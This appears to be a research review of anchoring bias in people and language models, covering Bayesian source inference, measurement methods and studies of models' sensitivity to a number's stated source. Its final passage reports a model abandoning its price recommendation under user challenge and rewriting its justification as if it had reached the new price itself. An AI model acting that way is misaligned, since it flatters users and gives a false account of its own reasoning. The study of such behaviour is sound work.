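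- A random device produces any number from 0 to 200 with equal probability.

The listener considers the two sources equally likely. The number is 120.

Someone who estimated the attendance at 100 and knows that 120 came from a random device should keep their estimate, because the device was just as likely to produce 120 whatever the attendance was.

If they know that it came from the informed speaker, they should combine it with their own guess. The weight on the speaker's number is

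weight = (listener's standard deviation)² ÷ [(listener's standard deviation)² + (speaker's standard deviation)²]

Here that is 400 ÷ (400 + 400), or one half. The listener's guess and the speaker's number are equally reliable, so the best estimate is halfway between them, at 110.

A listener who doesn't know the source first has to work out how likely each one was to produce 120. The random device spreads its probability evenly over 200 units, which gives 0.005 per unit. The listener is unsure of the attendance and the informed speaker makes errors, so the listener expects the speaker's numbers to follow a bell curve centred on 100 with a standard deviation of √(400 + 400), or about 28. The curve's height at 120 is about 0.011. The probability that the speaker was informed is therefore 0.011 ÷ (0.011 + 0.005), or about 0.69.

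The best estimate then follows from a single formula:

estimate = own guess + probability that the speaker was informed × weight × (number − own guess)

For 120, this gives 100 + 0.69 × 0.5 × 20, or about 107. The same calculation for higher numbers gives a less obvious result:

| Number heard | Probability that the speaker was informed | Estimate if the listener knows the speaker was informed | Estimate if the source is unknown |
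|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 0.69 | 110 | 107 |
| 140 | 0.51 | 120 | 110 |
| 160 | 0.23 | 130 | 107 |
| 180 | 0.05 | 140 | 102 |

When the source is unknown, the estimate rises at first and then falls back as the anchor increases. An informed speaker would hardly ever say 180, so a listener who hears it should conclude that it is probably random and mostly ignore it. How quickly the anchor's influence fades depends on the assumption that informed speakers rarely make very large errors. If they sometimes did, the listener should give a number like 180 more weight.

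The listener's own knowledge matters just as much. If their standard deviation were 5 instead of 20, the weight would be 25 ÷ (25 + 400), or about 0.06, and even hearing 120 from a speaker they knew to be informed would raise their estimate only from 100 to about 101. A more precise speaker deserves more weight. If the speaker's standard deviation were 10 and the listener's were still 20, the estimate after hearing 120 would be 116. This would justify exact figures having a larger effect on estimates, as long as speakers who give them do know more.

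The calculation also shows why an anchoring index means little without information about the source. A listener who reasons perfectly has an index of 0.5 if they know the speaker was informed and 0 if they know the number was random. If they don't know the source, the same perfect reasoning gives an index of about 0.34 for anchors of 80 and 120, but only about 0.02 for anchors of 20 and 180.

Someone who estimates 100 and then hears 120 from an unknown source relies on that number too much if they answer 115, and wastes some information if they stay at 100. A listener can also do the arithmetic correctly but start from a false belief about the source, for instance that half of all numbers come from informed speakers when hardly any do. Better information about the source should correct that error.

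In practice, the figures for the calculation are hard to get. Researchers can learn people's starting guesses by asking a separate group who see no anchor, as Jacowitz and Kahneman did. How reliable people expect a speaker to be is harder to measure, and few anchoring experiments have tried.

### Numbers that everyone can see are random

If anchoring were only an inference about the speaker, a number that people know to be random would have no effect. Many researchers use random anchors for this reason. *Incorporating the Irrelevant* (Chapman and Johnson, 2000) mentions an experiment in which people considered a number based on their phone number and then estimated the year of Attila the Hun's defeat in Europe. A phone number has nothing to do with Attila, so any effect on the estimate is a bias.

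In two of Chapman and Johnson's experiments, randomly generated anchors influenced even the people who said the anchor was uninformative. Those who considered it informative showed a larger effect in one experiment but a smaller effect in the other. If inference about the source caused the effect, it should have been larger for them in both experiments.

A number can influence people even when nobody has connected it with the question. Chapman and Johnson describe a study in which people who did five pages of calculations with large numbers then gave higher estimates of the incidence of cancer, while one page had no such effect. The higher estimates look more like a result of having the numbers in mind than of guessing what the experimenter meant.

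Absurd anchors, like the one for the Elbe, are also a problem for this explanation. People asked when Einstein first visited the United States were influenced as much by the years 1215 and 1992 as by 1905 and 1939. Cheek, Coe-Odess and Schwartz (2015), in *What have I just done?*, found that extreme and nonsensical numbers affected people's judgements of how many stairs they had just climbed. A listener who reasoned as in the lecture example would have dismissed these numbers as random.

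### Whether people believe the number is random

One reply is that people don't fully believe what experimenters tell them about randomness. They may suspect the experimenter fixed the wheel, or that a number from an official source contains hidden information. Ioannidis and colleagues report that about a third of the subjects in one experiment thought an anchor based on their social security number was informative.

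To remove such doubts, they had the 316 people in their wine experiment set their own anchors. Each person rolled a ten-sided die twice, with an experimenter watching, to produce a price between €0 and €9.90. Each participant then said whether they would sell a bottle of wine for that price, and gave the lowest price they would accept. The fifth of participants with the highest anchors asked for only 7 per cent more than the fifth with the lowest, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In a famous earlier set of experiments, the top fifth had given values two to three times as high as the bottom fifth.

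Ioannidis and colleagues also compared 19 studies of valuation. Anchors had a sizeable effect when they were informative or when people might have thought they were, but no effect when people could see that they were random. This supports the reply well, but only two of the studies used visibly random anchors, and one of those was the wine experiment. The finding also may not extend to factual questions. People can use their own taste to decide what a bottle of wine is worth to them, but many have little idea how many African countries belong to the United Nations.

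In a later experiment, reported in *Anchoring on valuations and perceived informativeness*, Ioannidis (2023) gave some people more information than others about how the anchor had come about, expecting this to reduce anchoring by leaving less room for doubt. Anchoring became stronger instead, which complicates the pragmatic account. Perhaps people made the Gricean inference, mistaken in this case, that a longer explanation meant the number mattered. But if more information and less information about randomness can both strengthen anchoring, the pragmatic account becomes hard to test.

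The lecture example shows roughly how much people must doubt that the number is random for the reply to work. If the listener is 90 per cent sure that it is random, hearing 120 should move their estimate only to about 102, and anchors of 80 and 120 would give an index of about 0.1. The index for the original wheel was 0.36. Because the weight on an informed number can't be more than 1, people would have to think there was at least about a one-in-three chance that the wheel's number was informative to produce an index that high. They might think that of social security numbers. It is harder to believe that they thought it of a wheel they watched spin, unless the instruction to start from its number made them reconsider.

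### Whether habits of conversation carry over

Another reply is that people respond to numbers out of habit. Grice suggested that people learn to be cooperative speakers as children and would find it hard to stop. Similarly, listeners who have spent a lifetime hearing numbers that were worth attending to may attend to a number even when told it is worthless. A language model could acquire an equivalent habit from its training text.

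If habit is the cause, numbers should have little effect when nobody puts them forward as part of the question. Recent evidence mostly supports this. An early study suggested that incidental numbers, such as the 97 in the restaurant name Studio 97, raise the prices people will pay. FORRT's *Incidental environmental anchors*, an entry in its replication atlas, lists two failed replications of that study. In the larger one, the effect was 0.04 standard deviations, compared with 0.30 in the original. In *Do Incidental Environmental Anchors Bias Consumers' Price Estimations?*, Shanks and colleagues (2020) contrast the weak evidence for incidental anchors with the much stronger evidence for anchors that come with a comparative question.

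This is also consistent with selective accessibility, because people who never compare a number with the answer have no reason to recall facts that fit it. The five pages of calculations still need explaining, too. According to Zhang and Schwarz, anchors that are not part of the conversation tend to have smaller effects, but these can be real.

Habit may explain where anchoring comes from, but it doesn't make anchoring rational. Someone who knows that a number is random and moves towards it anyway has made an error, even if the habit is useful elsewhere. Doubt is a better defence, because a person who seriously thinks the number may be informative should give it some weight. But doubt can't easily explain why people who call the number uninformative still move towards it.

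Pragmatic inference therefore explains much of anchoring, particularly with numbers that people have some reason to trust, but probably not all of it. Zhang and Schwarz similarly conclude that relevance makes an anchor more influential but isn't always necessary for it to have an effect.

### Where the three explanations differ

Many findings fit all three explanations. All three predict that people who know more about a subject will be less affected by an anchor, so showing that ignorance increases anchoring does little to distinguish them. *Anchoring-Based Causal Design (ABCD)* (2025) found that anchoring is specific to the concept in the question and persists over time, and takes this as support for selective accessibility. But someone who learned a useful fact from a speaker would also remember it and apply it only to the relevant subject.

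Changing the source of the number is the most informative test, because only pragmatic inference directly predicts that the same number will have less effect if it is random. Even this test isn't conclusive, because people may pay less attention to a random number and so spend less time recalling facts that fit it.

Very high or low anchors can also help separate the explanations. If people adjust to the edge of what they find plausible, making an absurd anchor more extreme should not change their estimates. If they are inferring something about the speaker, their estimates should move back towards their original guess. The result for Einstein's visit is closer to what adjustment predicts. Researchers need to look at the estimates themselves because the index would fall in both cases as the gap between the anchors grew.

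Effort matters least in the pragmatic account, because people usually understand quickly what a speaker means. This fits Röseler and colleagues' finding that time pressure had no detectable effect on anchoring. Asking people for arguments against an anchor is a less clean test, because the request itself can suggest that the anchor is wrong, as it may have for the car experts in Mussweiler and Strack's study.

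| What changes | Insufficient adjustment | Selective accessibility | Pragmatic inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Source:** the number is random instead of informed | No direct change | No direct change, provided people still make the comparison | Much less pull, and none if people are certain that it is random |
| **Knowledge:** the person knows more about the subject | Less pull, because the plausible range is narrower | Less pull, and none if they know the answer | Less pull, even from an informed speaker |
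| **Plausibility:** the anchor moves from believable to absurd | No pull within the plausible range; beyond it, estimates stay at the nearer edge | Less pull, unless people go on to test a value at the edge of the plausible range | Pull grows at first, then fades as the number becomes too strange to be informed |
| **Effort:** the person thinks for longer | Less pull, if they know which way to adjust | Little change, unless they recall facts that don't fit the anchor | Little change, unless they use the time to consider the source |
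| **Counter-arguments:** the person lists reasons against the anchor | Less pull, if the reasons make them keep adjusting | Less pull, because they recall facts from the other side | Less pull if the reasons cast doubt on the source; otherwise little change |

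## Measuring how far a mentioned number moves a model

To test the three explanations on a language model, researchers have to compare how far the same number moves its answers under different conditions. This is easier with models than with people. Someone who has just considered a high anchor can't answer the same question afresh with a low one, but a model can if each conversation starts with no record of the last. With some models, researchers can also read the probability of each possible answer, as Valencia-Clavijo did.

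### The procedure

A basic test has five steps:

1. Choose quantities with known true values, including some that the model probably knows only roughly.
2. Set a low and a high anchor for each quantity at fixed distances from the truth, for instance half and twice the true value.
3. Write three versions of each prompt: one with the low anchor, one with the high anchor and one with no anchor.
4. Send each prompt in a separate call, meaning a new conversation, so that the model never sees more than one anchor. Repeat the calls, because most models choose their words partly at random.
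5. Take the median answer for each version and compute the shift.

A number twice the true value may be absurd for one quantity and believable for another, so anchors set at a fixed distance from the true value may not be equally believable across questions. Jacowitz and Kahneman's percentile anchors avoid this problem, and *Bias by Necessity* (2026) used similar anchors when it adapted 20 of their questions for 12 models. But if those percentiles describe human guesses, a number most people find believable may be far outside the range of a well-informed model's answers. Percentiles of the model's own unanchored answers would be a better guide, provided those answers vary.

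Medians matter because models sometimes give extreme answers, and a few of these would badly distort an average. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) repeated several classic psychology experiments on gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI. On 3 to 4 per cent of questions about invented quantities, the model rejected an implausibly small anchor and gave an estimate many orders of magnitude higher.

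Researchers also need to decide before they start how to handle missing answers. If a model refuses more often after one anchor than after the other and the refusals are dropped, the remaining answers are no longer comparable across the two anchors. In another of Bose's experiments, the software at first classified refusals as unreadable text because it didn't recognise curly apostrophes.

### Three measures of the shift

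The ordinary anchoring index works poorly when the anchors are far apart. Suppose the true value is 1,000 and the anchors are 100 and 10,000. A model that answers 1,000 without an anchor gives 500 after the low one and 2,000 after the high one. The index is 1,500/9,900, or 0.15, and the high anchor accounts for most of both differences. The log anchoring index compares ratios instead:

log anchoring index = (ln estimate after high anchor − ln estimate after low anchor) ÷ (ln high anchor − ln low anchor)

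The log index here is ln 4 ÷ ln 100, or 0.30. Each anchor was wrong by a factor of ten and moved the answer by a factor of two, and the index gives both movements the same weight. The index only makes sense for positive quantities with a natural zero. *Bias by Necessity* includes a question about the highest temperature recorded in Antarctica, with anchors of 15°F and 85°F. In Celsius the low anchor is negative, so it has no logarithm.

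An anchor can also change how likely a model is to give each answer without moving the median. Total variation distance captures this by adding up the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities and halving the total:

| Answer | Probability with no anchor | Probability with a high anchor | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 40 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
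| 50 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| 60 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

The differences add up to 0.50, so the distance is 0.25. This means a quarter of the probability has moved to different answers. A distance of 0 means the two sets are identical, and 1 means they have no answers in common. The measure ignores direction, so a model that moved away from the anchor could have the same distance. It also treats a move from 40 to 50 the same as a move from 40 to 60. When researchers estimate the probabilities from written answers, two batches of 20 answers to the same prompt will usually differ a little by chance. The distance between two unanchored batches shows how much of the measured distance to attribute to chance.

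The logit difference suits multiple-choice questions. A logit is the raw score a model computes for each possible next token before converting the scores to probabilities. The difference between two logits equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. Suppose that without an anchor, a model gives the correct option a probability of 0.60 and the option matching the anchor 0.10. The logit difference is ln 6, or 1.79. If the anchor changes the probabilities to 0.45 and 0.30, the difference falls to ln 1.5, or 0.41. The model still favours the correct option, so its written answer may well be the same, but the odds of that option over the one matching the anchor have fallen from 6:1 to 3:2.

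### How the measurement can mislead

A model that knows the answer to a question will often score 0 on it, however strongly anchors affect its answers to other questions. Bose's model ignored anchors on familiar facts and followed them almost completely on invented quantities, so a test made up of well-known facts would have made it look immune. If a model's unanchored answers to a question are all correct and nearly identical, the question is a weak test of anchoring and belongs in a separate group.

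Models may also reproduce the published results of famous experiments from memory, so Valencia-Clavijo left the original wheel question out of the totals. In half of the tests, Bose told the model which effect the experiment was about. With invented quantities and no instructions about personality, the median anchoring index was 0.95 when the model wasn't told the effect and 1.01 when it was.

Naming the experiment in the prompt mattered far more in Bose's test of conformity, in which other participants all give an obviously wrong answer. The same model never agreed with them when the prompt didn't name the experiment, but did so 83 per cent of the time when it did. So its anchoring, unlike its conformity, did not depend on being told what the experiment was. The model may still have recognised the format unaided, but it probably wasn't repeating a memorised answer, because the content was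 invented.

Prompt wording can change the result altogether. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) measured anchoring in 2,430 versions of one experiment, combining nine models, three system prompts, three anchor distances, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers. The anchoring index ranged from clearly negative to above 1. A researcher could truthfully report consistent anchoring in three models from different companies while leaving out the many combinations that showed none.

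Some of that spread probably reflects real differences. A number in a comparative question should have more influence than one mentioned in passing, and a model will know some of the five answers better than others. Vaccaro presents the exercise as an illustration and takes no position on whether models anchor. As a remedy, Vaccaro proposes preregistration, in which researchers publish their hypotheses, exact prompts, model versions and exclusion rules before collecting data, and disclose any earlier trials.

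Running the same prompts more often does not remove the uncertainty that comes from the choice of wording. Suppose a researcher tests five wordings with 100 pairs of calls each, and the average shifts are 0, 4, 8, 14 and 24 units. The overall average is 10. If the shifts within each wording have a standard deviation of 10, and the researcher treats all 500 pairs as independent, the standard error is only about 0.4 and the effect looks certain. But the five averages vary widely, which gives a standard error of about 4.2. With only five wordings, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −2 to 22, so the researcher can't rule out that a new set of wordings would show no effect on average.

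Pagliaro's *Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models* (2026) made this comparison for eleven biases in eight models. According to Bose's summary, the uncertainty due to prompt wording was larger than the statistical uncertainty for most of the biases. As a result, many sizeable effects that were significant in an analysis of individual trials failed a cautious test that compared wordings. Anchoring was weak on factual quantities.

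The choice of questions raises the same issue. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) tested an instruction to restate every number in the prompt before answering. Anchoring fell on all five questions, by 0.015 on average. The confidence interval excluded zero when the analysis treated each test condition as a separate unit, but the result just missed significance when the analysis used the five questions as units (p = 0.057).

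Without an unanchored condition, an experimenter cannot tell whether the model followed both anchors or mostly one of them, or whether either anchor made its answer more accurate. In the example with anchors of 100 and 10,000, suppose the model's unanchored answer had been 600 instead of 1,000. Measured from 600 on the log scale, the low anchor would have moved the answer 10 per cent of the way towards itself and the high anchor 43 per cent, but the log index would still be 0.30.

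Including the anchor among the answer options can itself cause a shift. Suppose a model's average answer is 30 and a mention of 65 moves a fifth of its probability onto exactly 65, leaving the other answers in the same proportions. The average rises to 37, as if the anchor had pulled every estimate upwards. Removing 65 from the options and rescaling the rest brings the average back to 30, whereas a general pull would have left it higher. Copying the anchor may be rational, since a listener might think there is a one-in-five chance that the speaker mentioned the answer, but it is a different behaviour from adjusting too little or recalling one-sided facts. A list of options also supplies numbers, like the lists of television hours that Schwarz described, so even the control prompt contains hints.

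### What studies before 2025 found

Early work tested models that developers have since replaced, and its results are mainly of historical interest. Jones and Steinhardt (2022), in *Capturing Failures of Large Language Models via Human Cognitive Biases*, used anchoring and three other biases to look for weaknesses in models that write code. They altered prompts in ways that largely kept the meaning but seemed likely to trigger a particular error, then measured the loss of accuracy and checked the output for signs of that error.

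A loss of accuracy shows that the altered prompt did harm, which an anchoring index can't show. But accuracy doesn't measure how far an anchor moves a numerical estimate, and it stays the same when the model shifts from one wrong answer to another. *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (2025) later used the anchoring index to measure the anchor's effect separately from accuracy.

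Shaki, Kraus and Wooldridge (*Cognitive Effects in Large Language Models*, 2023) found no anchoring in GPT-3. GPT-3 could already answer the usual test questions, so they had it estimate the length of a string of 40 to 60 symbols in a line of code. An earlier line set a variable to a small number (10 to 29) or a large one (71 to 90). Across 840 queries, the average estimate was 41.5 after a small number and 41.3 after a large one.

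In another version, the earlier line gave a different string along with its true length. Estimates averaged 45.8 after a short example and 42.0 after a long one, a small shift in the opposite direction from anchoring. The study shows that GPT-3's estimates did not simply move towards any nearby number. But a variable in a program is not a suggestion about the answer, and the model was not asked to compare the two, so both selective accessibility and pragmatic inference would predict little effect. Shaki and colleagues also recorded only the most probable answer, so they could have missed smaller changes in the probabilities.

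Studies published by 2024 usually found that models anchor. Lou and Sun (2024), in *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models*, found that anchoring was widespread when hints were presented as facts or expert opinions. Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024) ran the broadest test, examining 30 biases in 20 models in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*. Their anchoring test asked the model to act as a manager and choose how much of a resource to allocate, in steps of 10 per cent from 0 to 100. In the anchored version, the prompt first asked whether the manager intended to allocate more than, say, 87 per cent. They sent the two versions in separate calls. Because models sometimes favour an option for its position, they also reversed the order of the options in half of the tests.

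The average anchoring score was 0.39, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no bias. Scores ranged from −0.05 for WizardLM-2 7B to 0.67 for Claude 3 Haiku, and 19 of the 20 models scored above 0. A program that chose at random scored 0.00, so the scoring method did not produce the effect by itself. This scale differs from the anchoring index, so 0.39 is not directly comparable with the 0.49 that Jacowitz and Kahneman found in people.

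This is good evidence that the question influenced the models, but much weaker evidence that they made an error, because the right allocation for an imaginary manager is a matter of judgement, and someone who asks about 87 per cent may be hinting that a large share would be reasonable.

### Results since 2025

In Valencia-Clavijo's November 2025 study, the wheel's anchors of 10 and 65 produced a median difference of 7.2 percentage points across the six models, which range from GPT-2 to Llama-2-7B. That is an index of 0.13, compared with 0.36 in people, though the comparison is loose because the model figure combines five questions. The estimates still mostly moved towards the anchor when the study used other pairs 55 points apart, from 15 and 70 up to 35 and 90. None of these models is the kind of assistant people use now, and the study had no unanchored condition.

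The study also estimated how much of each answer's probability was due to the anchor. It divided the prompt into four parts: the opening scene, the comparative question, the request for an estimate, and the anchor itself. It then computed the log-probability of every answer under each of the 16 combinations of parts and averaged the change from adding the anchor. This average is called a Banzhaf value, after a method for measuring voting power.

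The two kinds of evidence often disagreed. In GPT-Neo-125M, a higher anchor usually raised the estimate but lowered the anchor's average contribution. The average gives equal weight to all 101 answers, so it can rise when an anchor makes percentages in general more likely to come next, even if those near the anchor gain no more than the others. The shift in the estimate is more direct evidence of anchoring.

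Some models showed no shift in a pricing task. *Anchoring Bias in Generative AI* (2025) asked five models to set the launch price of a smartwatch. It ran each model 20 times after a low anchor and 20 times after a high one. The anchoring index was 13 per cent for GPT-4o and 6 per cent for GPT-4.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 3 Beta and Sonar gave the same price every time.

The study concludes that anchoring depends on the model. That holds for this task, but 20 identical answers give a researcher little more information than one. A model that assigns a high probability to one price may keep choosing it even when an anchor has made other prices more likely. The ranking could also have been different for another product, such as a less familiar one.

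### Why one score per model hides what matters

Many benchmarks reduce a model's results to a single figure for susceptibility to bias, which makes models easy to rank. *The Bias is in the Details* (2025) tested 45 models on eight biases with multiple-choice questions and found average susceptibility rates between 17.8 and 57.3 per cent. Such figures combine effects that can differ in direction. In *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, anchoring was the only bias that moved in the human direction, and nearly all the others moved in the opposite direction.

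An average bias score can hide how strongly a model anchors. In Malberg and colleagues' tests, Qwen2.5 72B and Llama 3.2 1B had the same overall score for the size of their biases, 0.32, but their anchoring scores were 0.63 and 0.15. The smaller model also failed to choose an option in a third of the tests, so its low anchoring score is little evidence of good judgement. A program that chose at random had the highest overall score, 0.54, because the score measured the size of biases regardless of direction, so inconsistency counted as bias.

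Valencia-Clavijo's composite score has a similar problem. It adds the shift in the estimate, the change in the anchor's Banzhaf value, and bonuses or penalties for whether the two agree, with weights that depend on statistical significance. Gemma-2B came first with 9.83 and Falcon-RW-1B fifth with 1.32, although both showed relatively large shifts. GPT-Neo-125M scored −1.95 even though its estimates mostly moved towards the anchors. Valencia-Clavijo warns that the ranking does not show how susceptible the models are in general.

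Bose had planned to give each effect a single replication score, but after seeing the results, he or she instead described the conditions under which each effect appeared. A single score would have been misleading for anchoring. Averaging the model's index for familiar facts with its index for invented quantities would give about 0.48, almost the same as the human figure, although neither index was close to that figure.

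An anchoring score alone can also hide how a model treats different sources. Suppose one model has an index of 0.6 for numbers from an informed source and 0 for random ones, while another has 0.3 for both. On a test split evenly between the two kinds of number, both models average 0.3. The first has a source selectivity of 0.6 and the second has none, so only the first uses what the prompt says about the number's source.

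## Changing what the model knows and who supplied the number

The most direct test of pragmatic inference is to change the source of the number. But a model that already knows the answer should not shift its answer toward the number, whoever supplied it, so a fair test must also account for what the model knows. Two experiments from 2026 each varied one of these factors. Joy Bose changed what the model could know, and An-Sheng Jhang changed what the prompt said about where the number came from.

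### Familiar facts and invented quantities

Bose asked gpt-oss-120B to estimate quantities that were either ordinary general knowledge or about invented commodities, which the model can't have learned about. Bose told the model what the experiment was about in half of the tests, and gave it an agreeable personality, a sceptical one or none. That makes six conditions for each kind of quantity, with 150 to 160 usable answers in each.

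On familiar facts, the median anchoring index was 0.000 in all six conditions. The model gave the answer it had learned, regardless of the anchor. On invented quantities, the index ranged from 0.90 to 1.01, so the model roughly repeated the anchor. The human figure of 0.49 is about halfway between the two.

Bose offers two readings of the result on invented quantities. The model may copy the number mechanically. Naming the experiment hardly changed the index, which gives this reading some support. Alternatively, using the anchor as the estimate was arguably rational, because it was the only information the model had about the quantity. Bose called the pattern mechanical in earlier drafts but now gives both readings equal weight.

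An ideal listener who trusted the speaker would produce the same two extremes, and so would a model that copies whenever it can't recall an answer.

The personality instructions help to rule out another explanation, that the model was trying to be agreeable. The sceptical personality was a one-sentence description of someone independent-minded and comfortable disagreeing with others. In Bose's conformity experiment, it stopped all three models tested from going along with a group's wrong answer. In the anchoring experiment, it lowered the index only from 0.95 to 0.90 when the prompt didn't name the effect, and from 1.01 to 0.98 when it did. Deference therefore seems to explain little of the anchoring. The result doesn't distinguish copying from inference, because a sceptic with nothing else to go on might still use the number.

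Bose compares the model with people and concludes that it lacks their middle range, in which they rely partly on the anchor and partly on what they know. This conclusion goes further than the experiment supports, because the experiment included no set of quantities that the model partly knows, where a middle range could have appeared.

Such a test could distinguish the two readings. Suppose a speaker's numbers are typically off by 20 units, and the model's uncertainty about three quantities is 5, 20 and 80 units. A sensible listener who trusted the speaker would have an index of about 0.06 for the first quantity, 0.5 for the second and 0.94 for the third. A model that either recalled an answer or copied the anchor would have an index near 0 or near 1 on each question.

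The researcher would have to examine each question separately, because if a model recalled half of the answers and copied the anchor for the rest, its average would look like a sensible compromise. The researcher would have to measure the model's confidence as well as its accuracy, since Owusu and Feldman found in *Anchoring Depends on Confidence and Post-Training in Language Models* (2026) that resistance to anchors depends on confidence rather than accuracy.

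Bose ran the anchoring experiment on one model at one randomness setting, and other models may not show the same extremes. Bose also did not vary the stated source of the number.

### The same number from a random device and a reliable source

Jhang's experiment in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* varied the stated source of the number. It used 50 factual questions with known answers, with a high anchor at 1.5 times the true value and a low anchor at the true value divided by 1.5. The prompt attributed each anchor either to a random-number generator, with a comparative question, or to a reliable reference source.

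Jhang used the log anchoring index. The high anchor is 2.25 times the low one, so an index of 0.5 means the estimate after the high anchor was 1.5 times the estimate after the low one. The table shows the averages when the models answered with a single number.

| Model | Index, random number | Index, reliable source | Source selectivity | 95% interval for selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −0.03 | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.29 to 0.65 |
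| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.34 to 0.61 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low reasoning | 0.04 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.04 to 0.31 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high reasoning | 0.03 | 0.01 | −0.03 | −0.25 to 0.12 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.04 | −0.02 | −0.05 | −1.26 to 1.14 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.95 | −0.37 | −1.32 | −2.85 to 0.04 |

(Selectivity for GPT-6.1 Sol covers 49 of the 50 questions, so it differs slightly from the gap between the two indices.)

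GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 behaved much as pragmatic inference predicts. They ignored a number from a random generator but moved their estimates almost halfway towards the same number when it came from a reference source. Selective accessibility does not easily explain this difference, because the random version also included the comparative question. It could explain it if the models gave little thought to a number they knew to be random.

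In a preliminary round, GPT-6.1 Sol and both versions of Gemini 3.8 Flash could already answer too many of the questions correctly for the questions to be a good test of anchoring. This can't fully explain why random numbers had no effect on GPT-6.1 Sol, because if it had answered every question from memory, numbers from the reference source would have had no effect either.

The opposite worry is that GPT-6.1 Sol trusted the reference source more than the ideal listener would. The source was wrong by a factor of 1.5 every time, so when the model moved towards it on a question whose answer it knew, it gave up a correct answer for a worse one. It may also have taken the prompt as a request to report what the reference said. An average of 0.43 could mean that it moved partway on every question, or that it adopted the source's figure on fewer than half of them and ignored it on the others. Jhang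 therefore treats selectivity as a measure of sensitivity to the stated source, not of accuracy.

Qwen3-8B's index of 0.95 for random numbers is poor evidence of the near-total copying that Bose found, because the 95 per cent interval runs from −0.20 to 2.24. A model that copied any number it saw would also have had an index near 1 for the reference source, but Qwen3-8B's was −0.37.

Noise is a more likely explanation. The small gap between the two anchors magnifies random variation in the answers. If a model's answers about an unfamiliar quantity differ by a factor of ten from one call to the next, chance alone can produce an index of 2.8 or −2.8 on that question. The same problem affects gpt-oss-120b. When Jhang repeated 40 of the single-answer calls from this experiment, GPT-6.1 Sol gave exactly the same answer 37 times and gpt-oss-120b only 14 times.

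Jhang also had the models give five weighted estimates and took the weighted average, which narrowed the intervals considerably for Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-120b. With this format, numbers from the reference source moved estimates towards them in all six set-ups, with indices from 0.16 to 0.60 and intervals that excluded zero. Random numbers had a clear effect only on gpt-oss-120b, whose index was 0.20. Selectivity was positive in all six set-ups, but its interval excluded zero only for GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash with high reasoning.

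Few of these results come from tests that Jhang preregistered. After the preliminary round, Jhang dropped the preregistered anchoring tests for GPT-6.1 Sol and both Gemini set-ups because those models knew too many answers, and Qwen3-8B had no preregistered tests. The remaining tests of random anchors, for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and gpt-oss-120b, found no significant effect. The selectivity figures are therefore descriptive. The two largest are far enough from zero that they are unlikely to be due to chance, but another researcher should confirm them with new questions.

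Another of Jhang's experiments suggests that even the smaller models can use information about a source. For each of 32 everyday decisions, the models gave the probability that one of two options was better for the person involved. When the prompt said that someone had set one option as the default at random, the average probability changed by no more than 1.5 percentage points in any model. It changed by between 50 and 72 points when the prompt said that an independent adviser who had reviewed the person's circumstances recommended an option.

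The random default moved Qwen3-8B by 0.1 points and the adviser's recommendation moved it by 64, so its erratic results with numbers probably don't come from an inability to tell random information from informed advice. The comparison is loose, however, because a recommendation states which option is better, while a default at most hints at it.

### Relevance and plausibility

Jhang's anchors were all within a factor of 1.5 of the truth, so a model could rarely have dismissed one as absurd. This helps isolate the effect of the label but does not test whether absurd numbers lose their influence. AnchorBench, a benchmark that Borjigin, Hermann and colleagues presented at the Conference on Language Modeling in 2026, addresses that question more directly. According to Jhang, it separates plausible anchors from irrelevant ones across several prompt pathways.

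Thirty of Jhang's questions came from the dataset behind *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*. That study found that irrelevant numbers affected models less than anchors related in meaning to the question, and attributed this to weaker associations between the irrelevant numbers and the quantity. A listener who considered relevance would show the same difference. Changing an anchor's content alters both its associations and its relevance, so the comparison can't show which of them matters. Jhang's design separates the two better because it keeps the number and the question the same.

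### Prices suggested by people of differing credibility

In business, the numbers people pass on usually come from someone who knows something about the subject. In *Confirmation Bias in LLM Pricing Recommendations*, Cohen and Hage-Youssef asked Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini to recommend a launch price for a premium T-shirt. The brief gave a unit cost of $12, a target margin of at least 50 to 60 per cent, and competitors' price ranges, including $40 to $95 for premium basics. With no suggested price, the median recommendation over 1,000 runs was $65 for Claude and $58 for GPT.

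The researchers then added a sentence attributing a suggested price to an intern, a colleague, the user's manager, an unnamed consulting firm, McKinsey, another language model or "a previous analysis". The prices ran from $10, which is below the unit cost, to $1,000. Each model answered 300 times for every combination of source and price.

Both models gave a suggested price less weight as it became harder to justify. They still partly complied with $160, far above the range for premium basics, so Cohen and Hage-Youssef added $1,000 to find out where the effect broke down. Pragmatic inference predicts that a number's influence will fade as it becomes implausible.

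Claude's answer moved further when the source was more credible. But for GPT, the source mattered most when the suggested price matched the one it usually recommended. When the suggested price was further from its usual one, GPT's answer depended mainly on the number and much less on who had proposed it.

Claude's pattern is more sensible. If a suggestion agrees with what a listener already thinks, the estimate stays the same however much they trust the speaker. Trust should matter most when a believable number disagrees with the listener's own view, and in that case it affected GPT's estimates less.

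Cohen and Hage-Youssef describe these shifts as confirmation bias and assume that a good adviser would be independent. But the product had no sales history, and they acknowledge that the brief supported a range of defensible prices. A consulting firm's price is therefore some evidence, and an adviser who ignored it could be wasting useful information. A manager's price is more ambiguous, because it may be a request as well as an opinion. None of the seven sources supplied an obviously meaningless number, so the experiment can't show how far a random one would have shifted the models' answers.

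The case for calling the behaviour an error is stronger when the suggestion comes after the model has answered. In another version, the model recommended a price first, and the user then challenged it with a different price and a source. Claude often switched, frequently to almost exactly the suggested price, and rewrote its justification as if it had worked out the new price itself. GPT revised its recommendations more cautiously.

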